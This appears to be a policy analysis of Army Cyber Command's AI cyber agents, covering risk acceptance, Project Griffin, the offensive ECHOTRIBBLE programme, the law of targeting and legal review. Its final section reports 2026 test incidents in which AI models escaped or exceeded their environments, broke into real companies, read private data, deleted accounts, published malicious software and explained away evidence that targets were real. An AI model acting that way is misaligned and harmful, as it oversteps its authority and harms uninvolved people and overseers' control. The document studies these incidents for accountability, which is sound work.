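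Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point", and credited the tight framework around them. He didn't define straying, but it evidently doesn't include ordinary errors, since he has described how agents make mistakes and get retrained. The command's own record covers about six months of agents working while people watched them. It is mildly reassuring about supervised agents but gives little evidence of how the same agents would behave with nobody checking, which is what the board has to decide.

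### From oversight to accepting risk

A half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 strongly influenced the command's thinking about autonomy. U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the 14 companies that sent senior executives. They discussed an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapt the attacks faster than human defenders could respond. The exercise was a seminar rather than a simulation. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis, and officers and officials asked questions.

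Eubank came away with 19 points, none about a product. He says in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* that the most important was determining how much risk the command would accept in using agents. He told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, suggested that how much humans are involved might depend on the situation, with more risk acceptable under heavy attack in wartime than in peacetime.

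If the board aimed only to keep agents safe, it would naturally supervise them until they had proved reliable, but if it aims to balance risks, it must also count the harm from acting slowly. Suppose one in every hundred computers an agent disconnects is healthy. On a quiet day, that error is a nuisance, and a person may as well check each case. During an attack that takes over a new computer every few seconds, the errors would be worth accepting because waiting for a person to check could lose the whole network.

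The argument is sound within limits, but the exercise provided little evidence for it. The scenario assumed an enemy faster than any human defender, which largely predetermined the conclusion that humans must sometimes let agents act alone. Nobody measured how often an agent would make a bad situation worse. Many of the executives also came from firms that sell AI or automated security tools, so their advice was unsurprising, though that doesn't make it wrong.

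Loosening the rules in wartime would also mean giving the agents the most freedom when the network was changing fastest and a capable enemy was trying to deceive them. If they had worked under supervision until then, nobody would have seen them work alone. A commander who may need unsupervised agents in a war therefore has a strong reason to try them unsupervised in peacetime, on tasks where mistakes would do little harm.

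Eubank has taken two positions that are awkward to combine. In August he said that humans were responsible for all the risk and that the command had not released any agents to assume risk themselves. He said the daily discussion was about whether a given risk was for a human to answer or whether an agent could. But in April, after the exercise, he had said of AI that "it's not just about augmenting the human", and that if it were, the Army would be further behind than it believed. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* also reports him saying that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived. The command's 2025 roadmap had put semi-autonomous agents as late as 2033.

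One way to reconcile the two is to assume that humans check everything now and will check less as the agents improve. Eubank probably means this, since he has also talked about reducing the guardrails step by step. But the idea of a risk that "an agent can answer" is confused if it means more than that, because an agent can take a risky action but cannot answer for the result. Captain Kenneth McGaffey makes the same point in The BYTE about agents that write code, which bear no responsibility for the security holes they leave. When the board lets an agent work alone, the risk stays with the people who allowed it, above all Eubank, who as commander keeps overall responsibility under Army policy. Humans will still hold all the risk as the agents get more autonomy, but they will know less about it.

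### What Project Griffin adds

The exercise also led to Project Griffin, a pilot for agents that respond to intrusions. In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh says the agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledges that this raises policy and legal questions. More than a hundred companies applied. The Army had narrowed the field to two by 12 October, and late that month it named them as Amazon Web Services, which had taken part in the exercise, and World Wide Technology. The pilot is worth $2.6 million, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). A different part of the command, Task Force Secure, will run the system under a lieutenant colonel.

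The Army's call for proposals comes closer to a written rule than anything published about Task Force Lexington. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces its main terms. Once suspicious activity meets set thresholds, the software analyses the context and acts through existing security tools, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic. It must open or update a service ticket for every action so that people can trace what it did. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* adds that administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the "confidence thresholds" that govern each level of response. A master kill switch must stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an undo function must reverse commands the agents have given.

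Under this design, permission depends on the individual action rather than the agent's record in its job. The design resembles Oktenli's proposal for controls that vary with the stakes. It also gives a commander a definite choice, such as setting a threshold at 99 percent, that investigators can examine afterwards.

The confidence score can mislead because it estimates only whether a threat is real, not how much damage a mistaken response would do. Even a perfectly calibrated system that took 10,000 actions a day at 99 percent confidence would make about 100 mistakes daily. A commander might tolerate 100 briefly blocked laptops but not one disconnected logistics server in the middle of a deployment. The kill switch stops only pending actions, and undoing a command restores the setting but not the hours of service that a unit lost.

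Griffin could also give attackers more targets. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, warned companies that vulnerable agents moving around the network would leave it more exposed. In one incident that summer, a commercial model under test broke into another company, which Sok called a reality check.

### Is an agent like a junior operator?

Eubank said in October that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and limits what the agents may do because they are basic. It loosens those limits as they learn. He said the guardrails come from what people have learned over the years about running, defending and attacking networks.

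Treating a new agent like a novice has advantages. The Army already knows how to move novices from supervised practice to independent work, so it had no good reason to invent another method. New agents start with narrow permissions. Unlike many software projects, the arrangement also identifies whom to question when something goes wrong, starting with the agent's human partner, then the colonel who leads the task force, and then Eubank.

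The comparison with a recruit is weaker as a guide to what an agent will do. Agents can fail in ways that recruits do not, and guardrails based on human mistakes may not cover those failures. First Lieutenant Alexander Enriquez gives an example in The BYTE. An AI model correctly told him that a nautical mile is about 1.15 miles. When his friend then asked why a nautical mile was smaller, the model accepted the false premise and explained why. A supervisor who asks an agent why a computer is compromised could get an equally fluent explanation even if the computer is not compromised.

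Copies of an agent also share the same blind spots, so a misunderstanding about one type of server can lead to the same wrong action on every such server in the Army within minutes. An enemy who finds a message that fools one copy can use it on all of them. A second copy is therefore a poor check on the first, whereas human analysts have different educations, and one will often spot what another missed.

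Retraining an agent to correct one mistake, such as rebooting a server without asking, can change how it behaves in other tasks, whereas correcting a private for the same mistake leaves the private's other work unchanged. The retrained agent may therefore behave differently from the one that qualified. The retesting rule in Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyber agents, and Eubank hasn't said whether they must requalify after retraining.

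A recruit who ignores orders can also be disciplined, and the risk of losing rank, pay or a career makes most recruits ask before doing something drastic. An agent has nothing to lose, so only people can be punished for its mistakes. Its human partner is the person closest to its work, but punishing the partner could be unfair. A junior analyst who has to vouch each day for three months' worth of work would be close to the scapegoat described in the Australian doctrine. If the board decided that the agent needed no closer supervision, the board's superiors should be held more accountable than the analyst.

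All of this applies to agents on the Army's own network, where the command can at least see the machines, cut the connection and restore a backup. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* that the Army also wants agents that hack its adversaries, under a planned programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Eubank has not said whether the same board would decide what those agents may do alone.

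The people who check the agents need to understand the work well. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* on Pentagon plans to make AI a basic part of that training. Courses can explain how models fail in general, but recognizing when an agent has misread a particular log takes experience. Analysts have traditionally gained that experience by doing the routine jobs that the command is now giving to agents. McGaffey foresees the same problem among Army programmers, because if the Army abolishes the basic developer, it will eventually run out of senior ones.

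## The Army's planned offensive agents and the law of targeting

ECHOTRIBBLE, Army Cyber Command's programme for building agents that attack enemy networks, is at an early stage. If one of these agents made a mistake, the command could not cut a connection or restore a backup in the enemy's network. The law that a commander would have to apply before releasing such an agent already exists, and most of it depends on what the commander can foresee.

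### What the Army asked for

Biddle, who reports for The Intercept, obtained documents that the command had sent to possible contractors. In them, the command asks for AI agents that can navigate computer systems on their own and "neutralize" targets there. In a question-and-answer document, the command said that the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions and that neutralizing could include disabling a threat completely or temporarily, or deleting it from the target. Soldiers have done most of the Army's hacking so far, and the command wants software to carry out some of these attacks.

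Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found event pages and slides about the programme on the public website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a nonprofit that runs the effort with the command's technology centre. According to the website, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Companies submitted 65 white papers, and an assessment team picked one bid on 8 October, but the center did not name the bidder. According to slides from June, a prototype was due about 23 November, six months after the start of work. That date was probably too optimistic, since the winner still had no contract in October, and the Army does not appear to have announced a prototype.

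Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's report, describes two requirements that are in tension. The Army could give the agents initial "predefined triggers" that dictate what and where to attack, but the agents must also be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". These requirements are compatible if soldiers choose the target and the agent chooses the route, which is roughly how an officer would brief a patrol. It is unclear whether the triggers would also govern what the agent does to other machines on the way.

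The agents would report back as little as possible and remove themselves when they finished. This is sensible in an enemy's network, but it would leave the commander with very little information during the operation and investigators with few records afterward.

### What the Army did not answer

Pearl noted in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (2026) that the command did not respond when Biddle asked how it would keep the software from causing inadvertent damage. Its silence proves little, since armed forces seldom discuss offensive tools and this one may not exist yet. Pearl doubted that the Army had got a working hacking tool from the project so far. Still, outsiders do not know who would approve a release or what an agent should do if it lost contact.

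Biddle's critics gave different reasons for concern. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group seeking a moratorium on AI development, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralize threats. He pointed out that AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their targets. Bot Mutiny reports that William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, said current public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea, so an agent with a goal and poorly built controls may well pursue it in ways its operators did not intend.

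Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, raised the objection most relevant to the law. He accepted that the agent might well hit its target, but asked how it would get there. It might go through an American water utility where the enemy had installed its control software, and disable the utility too. Checking that the target is military would not prevent this. The utility's computer might even be a lawful target, since the enemy is using it, and then the commander would have to weigh the military gain against the loss of water. An agent could hardly do this if it detected only a hostile program on a server.

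### Stuxnet's fixed conditions

Software that attacks without an operator is not new. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, worked without live instructions once a person had helped it get into the plant's computer system. Iran had to replace the centrifuges the worm damaged. Liivoja and Väljataga say Stuxnet was arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on how one defines a weapon.

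Yet its makers, reportedly the United States and Israel, had written the conditions for attack into the worm's code, so they could test them and know what would trigger the sabotage. They could not predict how far the worm would spread, and it infected many computers that had nothing to do with the plant. But it sabotaged only equipment that met its conditions, so the spread did far less harm than it might have.

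An agent that judges for itself whether a machine is a threat has no comparable list of conditions for anyone to inspect. Its developers may be able to limit where it goes, and would then know more about its spread than Stuxnet's makers did, but they would know less about what will trigger it. Not knowing what will trigger an agent is worse for a commander than not knowing how far it will spread, because a worm that spreads too far may do nothing, whereas an agent that misjudges a machine may disable it.

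ECHOTRIBBLE's "predefined triggers" could narrow the difference, depending on how the Army builds them. If a trigger is a strict test in ordinary code that the agent must pass before it can damage anything, the commander can know the conditions, much like Stuxnet's makers did. If an AI model interprets a trigger written in plain English, the commander knows only what someone asked the model to look for.

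In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) try to measure this kind of control. They score a weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state using it can understand, predict and override it, how much time the state has to intervene, and how well it can audit the weapon afterwards. Stuxnet scores 0.60 for understanding and 0.55 for prediction, but only 0.29 for override. Its weighted total is 0.44, about half the score they would require for a target that was 85% likely to be civilian.

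The scores and weights are presented as illustrative, so the total deserves little trust. The gap between foresight and override is more believable, and it matters legally. Stuxnet's makers relied on planning because they could do little once the worm was inside. A commander of silent agents would also have to rely on planning, but with much less predictable software.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

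The rules of distinction and proportionality, and most of the rules on precautions, apply to attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. The United States has not ratified the treaty. But Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor and former adviser to US commanders in the field, writes in Liivoja and Väljataga's book that its main rules on precautions bind every state as customary law.

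The concept of violence is hard to apply to cyber operations. The best-known attempt is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), by a group of experts led by the law professor Michael Schmitt. The manual treats a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Nayak and colleagues point out that the experts disagreed on whether an operation also counts as an attack if it stops a system from working without physically damaging it.

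The Army's definition of neutralizing covers acts on both sides of this disagreement. Wrecking a generator through its controls is an attack under any interpretation. Permanently disabling a server probably is too, at least if someone must replace parts to get it working again. Blocking the server for an hour probably isn't, and lawyers dispute whether deleting data counts as damage. An officer who authorises an agent to "neutralize" a target without specifying how may therefore not know whether the rules on attacks apply.

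It would be unwise to assume that they don't, because the agent might choose a more destructive method than the officer intended, or a brief interruption might do lasting damage to something that depends on the server. The duty of constant care also covers military operations that fall short of an attack. Jensen applies this duty to everyone who conducts cyber operations, so it would cover an agent's movement through a network as well as its final action.

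Nayak and colleagues consider it an open question whether an operation counts as an attack when no human selected the target. This seems a lesser problem, because the definition of an attack depends on the effects one can expect. A commander who releases an agent expecting it to wreck machines has launched an attack, even if the agent picks the machines.

### Who has to check the target

Article 57 of the protocol requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check the target. Lawyers disagree about whether software may do this for them.

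Jensen sees no legal obstacle because, he argues, the law requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He notes that states have never agreed otherwise. Greece and Germany hold that the law requires some human control over the choice of targets, while the United Kingdom says that direct human involvement in every detailed action may not be practical or desirable. Jensen's standard is the "best application possible" of the law by any means, not just by humans. He would therefore let software distinguish civilian machines from military ones if it could do so more reliably than an analyst.

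Jensen also denies that this would leave nobody responsible. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot relies on a targeting cell's review of the target, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance. The people who planned such an attack and the commanders who ordered it already share responsibility for it, and Jensen sees no reason why that should change when a machine selects the target.

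The example is good evidence about responsibility but weak evidence about checking targets. A targeting cell that included a lawyer had examined that target before the pilot took off. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network will meet machines that nobody has examined, and it may attack one without any human analysis. Jensen would presumably answer that the agent must then do the analysis properly. He accepts that no state may field a weapon that cannot do so, and that technology currently lacks human-like judgment. His argument therefore removes a legal objection to future agents without showing that today's agents meet this requirement.

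The experts under Schmitt are stricter. They hold that constant care requires awareness of the situation "at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage" of an operation, and that the people who plan or execute it may never ignore its effects on civilians. Jensen, a member of the group, quotes this with approval but concludes that operators must ensure that the *system* can exercise constant care. His conclusion is right only if a machine's awareness may replace a person's. The experts' wording suggests that it may not, although they did not have self-directed agents in mind. Liivoja and Väljataga observe that the manual recognises that worms and software agents can act autonomously but does not examine the legal consequences.

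The word "feasible" limits what a commander must do. According to the manual, someone who just delivers a cyber weapon against a predetermined target need take only the measures feasible in that position. But this does little to excuse the officer who chose the weapon. If checking became impossible because the commander picked an agent that hardly communicates, the commander should have to show that no better means was available.

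Peter Margulies, another law professor, takes a position between these two in Liivoja and Väljataga's book. He would allow autonomous cyber tools, partly because they respond fast, but he is concerned that they lack judgment about context, that a small change in their input can greatly change their output, and that people often cannot explain what they did. He therefore wants armed forces to take precautions well before an operation and to learn from it afterwards.

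Armed forces should map the enemy's network in advance, use a second system to monitor the main agent, plan how to repair unintended damage, and regularly review how the software has performed in the field. Margulies thinks that an armed force that did all this would comply with the rule of precautions.

Mapping and a watchdog would suit ECHOTRIBBLE reasonably well, provided the watchdog does not share the agent's blind spots. The other two precautions, review and repair, conflict with secrecy. An agent that removes itself may leave little to review, and an army that offers to repair a foreign hospital's computers comes close to admitting that it damaged them. Margulies would also let repairs reduce the civilian harm that counts against an attack. That is fair for a corrupted database with a good backup, but a repair cannot undo the effects of an afternoon in which surgeons had no patient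 records.

Jensen seems right that the law does not require a person to approve every target. But Margulies's approach is more useful to a commander, because his precautions produce evidence for deciding whether a particular agent is fit to operate unsupervised.

### Whether a commander can do it all before launch

Attackers must also call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A fired shell cannot be recalled, and Jensen accepts that some attacks cannot be stopped after launch. He still holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack, whether the reason comes from outside or from the weapon's own observations.

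Much then depends on when an agent's attack begins. An agent may spend days in a network, learning things that its commander did not know, before it damages anything. It is closer to a patrol with orders to blow up a radar, whose leader must hold fire on finding that the building is now a school. A commander might say that the attack begins on release, as if the agent were a shell in flight, but that comparison is wrong because a shell lands within minutes and its path is settled when it leaves the barrel.

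Analysts can still do some of the checking beforehand. They can verify that a known server belongs to the enemy's air defences, and the result will hold until someone reassigns the server. They cannot check machines they don't know exist, so for those the commander can only forbid the agent to cause damage or trust it to classify them correctly.

Proportionality requires even more advance knowledge. The commander has to estimate which civilian services an attack might interrupt, for how long, and whether the disruption would be excessive relative to the advantage gained. Jensen cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who sees nothing in the rule that requires a human to make this judgment, but also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that a system can learn the rule, since training would require precise labels that hardly exist for such judgments. A simpler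 difficulty is that the value of disabling a server depends on the wider campaign, so someone has to give the agent information such as whether aircraft are due overhead in an hour.

A commander cannot cancel an attack in advance, because cancelling is a response to facts that emerge later. But a commander can prepare for it. The software could stop at a fixed time, when it meets a machine outside an approved list, or on a signal. To receive a signal, the agent must listen for messages, which may give it away. A deadline and an approved list don't require listening, so a commander who insists on silence should at least require both.

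### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Lawyers should have examined the agent before any commander faces these choices. Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The examination concerns the weapon and its expected uses, so a favourable result does not make any particular attack lawful.

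Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, two specialists in these reviews, write in Liivoja and Väljataga's book that the article leaves much to each state. The treaty does not define a weapon, a means or a method of warfare, and it prescribes no procedure. Each state therefore decides whether software falls within its own definitions, and it has no legal duty to review software that does not. When they wrote, the treaty had 174 parties, but only a limited number of those that carry out reviews had publicly acknowledged that their duty extends to cyber tools. According to Nayak and colleagues, none has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

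Some scholars and courts hold that states outside the treaty, including the United States, have a narrower customary duty to review means of warfare in good faith before fielding them. The Pentagon's own review rules apply regardless, so a lawyer will probably examine ECHOTRIBBLE at some point, though the public may never learn the lawyer's conclusion.

Schmitt and the military lawyer Jeffrey Biller have argued that a method of warfare need not involve a weapon. Tattersall and Copeland agree, although they think such cases are rarer. On this view, a state cannot avoid review merely by denying that code is a weapon, because the way soldiers plan to fight with the code may itself need a review.

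Tattersall and Copeland expect autonomous cyber tools to challenge conventional review practice, and it is easy to see why. A rifle that passes its review in March is the same rifle in June. Software may not be, and its behaviour can change for several reasons:

- **Developers update it.** Reviewers can handle this by treating a significant update as a new weapon, as long as someone tells them about it and agrees on what "significant" means.
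- **The agent learns during operations.** Jensen wants follow-up reviews for weapons that adapt or learn on the battlefield. But if an agent adapts on Tuesday and attacks on Wednesday, the follow-up will come too late.
- **The software stays the same but meets a new network.** An AI agent may then do something that nobody saw in testing, even though nobody has altered a line of its code.

The last of these is the hardest for reviewers, because no event prompts another review. ECHOTRIBBLE may complicate review further. According to Stanciuc, the June slides gave an example in which the software makes copies of itself for different kinds of device. A separate legal review for every copy would be impractical, but lawyers who had examined only the original would know little about the copies unless they had also examined the process that produces them.

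A partial solution is to review the agent's limits instead of its behaviour. Tattersall and Copeland define autonomous cyber capabilities as software that acts within predetermined, though potentially broad, parameters. If the parameters are narrow and something outside the AI model enforces them, reviewers can approve the agent for any behaviour that stays within them. They might allow it on isolated military networks and prohibit it on networks that civilians share. The commander would then receive conditions that can be checked, and would have to know whether the enemy's network met them.

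### An example with forty machines

Suppose a commander wants to disable a server that directs an enemy's air defences. To reach it, an agent has to pass 40 machines and classify each as military or civilian. In tests, the agent got 2% of its classifications wrong. Assume for now that its errors are independent, so that one mistake does not make another more likely. The chance that it classifies all 40 machines correctly is then 0.98^40, or about 45%, which leaves about a 55% chance of at least one error.

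That doesn't make its release unlawful, because the law of targeting does not prohibit every mistake. Convicting the commander if things went wrong would require meeting stricter conditions. The commander needs to know what happens after an error. If the agent can damage only the air defence server, a wrong classification may just mean that it passes through a clinic's computer. If it is allowed to neutralize anything it takes for a threat, the same error could shut the clinic's computer down.

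Mistaking a civilian machine for a military one endangers civilians, while the opposite mistake wastes time. If only a quarter of the errors were of the dangerous kind, the chance of at least one dangerous error would fall to 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%.

The commander could have an officer approve every step. At five minutes each, 40 approvals take three hours and twenty minutes, so the commander has to know whether the server will still be worth attacking by then. The agent also has to communicate at every step, which may expose it. And the approvals catch only the errors the officer can spot, and the officer may miss many if the agent's own report is the only source of information.

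Another option is to confine the agent to part of the network. Suppose analysts have confirmed that 30 of the 40 machines are on a purely military segment, and civilians share the other 10. The agent could act without approval on the 30, where a wrong classification cannot hit a civilian machine, and wait for approval before acting on the other 10. The table compares these options on the cautious assumption that any error on a shared or unverified machine could harm civilians.

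| How the commander releases the agent | Time spent on approvals | Chance that at least one dangerous error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Alone past all 40 machines | None | 55% |
| With approval at all 40, by an officer who catches half the errors | 200 minutes | 33% |
| With approval at all 40, by an officer who catches 90% of the errors | 200 minutes | 8% |
| Alone on the 30 military machines, with approval at the other 10 by an officer who catches 90% | 50 minutes | 2% |

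The bounded area is both faster and safer than approving every action, but only because analysts did their work beforehand. The commander has to know that their map is current, that no civilian service runs on the military segment, and that the boundary will hold even if the agent tries to reach a machine outside it. If the map is wrong, the 2% figure is meaningless. The commander should also ask whether disabling a different server would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, because the protocol then requires choosing that server.

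The assumption of independent errors is probably false as well. If 20 of the machines run the same unusual software and the agent misunderstands that software, the agent may get all 20 wrong. For the same average error rate, clustered errors make a flawless journey more likely and a disastrous one much more likely. A commander who has seen only the average cannot tell whether the errors cluster, so the testers should report which kinds of machine the agent gets wrong.

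It is also hard to show that an agent is accurate enough to operate on its own. To keep the chance of any error on this journey below 5%, its error rate would have to be under about 0.13% per machine. Testers would need to see roughly 2,300 correct classifications in a row to be 95% confident of that, and the test machines would have to resemble the enemy's. An enemy could quickly make the results obsolete by disguising military machines as civilian ones, or the reverse.

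The commander should not release the agent if nobody can supply this information. An officer who does not know whether the error rate is 2% or 5% is accepting a 55% to 87% chance of at least one error, without knowing what an error would do. Withholding the agent also carries a risk, because the air defences stay on and pilots may die. The commander would still have to decide how else to attack the server. A missile would need the same legal assessment, and it might kill the technicians in the building, whom the agent would not have harmed.

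## The 2026 tests in which AI agents broke into real networks

No armed force appears to have published an account of an AI agent exceeding its orders. The best public record of agents exceeding their authority comes from AI developers, several of which disclosed in 2026 that models under test had broken into real organisations' computers. These were company tests, not military operations, but a military investigator would ask much the same questions about them: who set the task and its limits, who could have noticed the breach, why the agent continued, and who was held responsible.

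In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases involving its Claude models. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. In each run, a single model worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

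### What the agents did

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, which made its task impossible. It tried to quit, but a second setup error kept the quit command from working, and it tried seven more times before the run ended. Meanwhile, it took control of an outsider's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information.

Claude Opus 4.7 attempted another exercise four times and each time mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had nearly the same name. It downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account.

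During an exercise, an unreleased research model's target machine was shut down on schedule. The model looked for another target and broke into an unrelated company's systems, but stopped attacking when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic is most worried by the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers install code from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database. The model did nothing to limit the damage, which was fairly small because the library removed the software within an hour and because, Anthropic believes, all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it.

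### Who set the boundary, and who noticed

Anthropic wrote the instructions, and an outside company, Irregular, built the environment. Anthropic's first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the runs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

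The models had a goal and a false statement about their surroundings, but their instructions did not say which systems they could attack. An officer who sent out a patrol with orders like that would deserve criticism whatever the patrol did next. Anthropic thinks stating the limits clearly would probably have kept the models off the internet.

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement of a similar incident on 21 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July and halted its cyber tests the same day. It found three of the four cases the next day, the earliest of them from April. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August, when it was assembling files for METR, which it had asked to investigate. The first review had missed that case because it relied on an AI agent to search the records and missed some of them. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else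 as serious.

Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations from the July disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusion. Before its review, Anthropic could have said in good faith what General Eubank said in October, that none of its agents had strayed. How far such a statement can be trusted depends on how thorough the search behind it was.

### The setup error and the agents' conduct

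In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' behaviour. It thought the models had arguably been reasonable to treat everything they found as part of a simulation.

By September it had revised its assessment and found two faults in the models' conduct: biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to do harm to finish a task).

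The new verdict relies on experiments that nobody could perform on a human subordinate. Anthropic had complete records of each model's actions and written reasoning, so it could restart a model at a chosen step, change one fact and see what the model did next.

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated such output as real only about 1% of the time. So the model could recognise signs that a system was real, but it explained them away when it had a task to finish.

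Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged in 88% of replays that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet.

Opus 4.7 identified the company as real, but it treated the reachable website and matching name as evidence that it had permission. In replays it acted against the real site about 69% of the time, and more evidence that the company was genuine did not meaningfully change that rate. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. These results are valuable evidence for an investigator because they suggest that one more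 sentence in the orders would have prevented the attack.

The research model stopped without being told to, which seemed encouraging in July but may have been luck. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic gave it a way to report a broken exercise without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit. Agents given an impossible task evidently need a working way to stop.

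Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably right, but the setup error doesn't excuse the agents' behavior. When Anthropic placed a newer model, Opus 5, at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined every time, while Mythos 5 declined in only about 23% of replays. Both models faced the same setup error, so the difference in behavior came from the models.

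Yet Opus 5 almost always continued when Anthropic placed it at the research model's decision point. These replays are only rough evidence because they tested a single step and began from another model's actions. Still, a unit that approved Opus 5 after seeing only the first result would have badly misjudged it.

The agents' conduct also had human causes. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that teach a model to accept failure when something legitimately blocks its task, but it released a version without them, partly because its staff found that version much more usable. The released version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. A commander using the model could not have known about that choice, so an inquiry into a military agent would have to question the supplier as well as the unit.

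### Who answered

Anthropic responded as a company, and neither of its two accounts names anyone who approved the faulty setup. It notified the victims, published its findings and agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff. In July, it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also called the incidents a "failure of operational security", a phrase TechSpot mocked as "corpo-speak".

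Anthropic deliberately follows a "blameless" approach, which looks for causes instead of culprits so that people will speak freely. This probably helped it to correct its July verdict within weeks. But military accountability also requires consequences for identified people, which this approach does not provide. An armed force would need both a search for causes and a disciplinary inquiry, and should probably keep them separate, since soldiers who expect punishment tend to say less.

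### OpenAI, Meta, Google and the UK institute

In the OpenAI case, the company's models broke out of an isolated environment it had built, using a previously unknown flaw, and got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The isolation was real but too weak for the models OpenAI was testing. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar considers this a story more about containment than about an attacker.

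That is a sensible reading for a commander, who can control a network's barriers more easily than a model's tendencies, but the models' willingness to attack matters too. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack with deliberately easy flaws, to test willingness rather than skill. None of the released models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. Wayne Sok, the Army manager who called the real incident a reality check, stressed that its effects were unintended, according to DefenseScoop. He asked companies to imagine the effects an adversary would seek on purpose.

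Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) lists models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among those that reached real systems during tests that summer, usually by basic means. One careless contractor cannot fully explain intrusions by models from four leading developers. Even where a developer has confirmed an intrusion, an investigator still has to establish who drew the boundary and why the agent crossed it.

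The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5 and adds that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Because the connection had not been left open by mistake, this case is stronger evidence about the agent's conduct than Anthropic's own four incidents. It also shows that an agent may need network access for its work without having permission to attack what it finds there.

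### What agents can now do unaided

The intrusions that summer mostly exploited weak security, but the institute's latest results make it much less likely that well-defended networks would stop a commander's straying agent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes its hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

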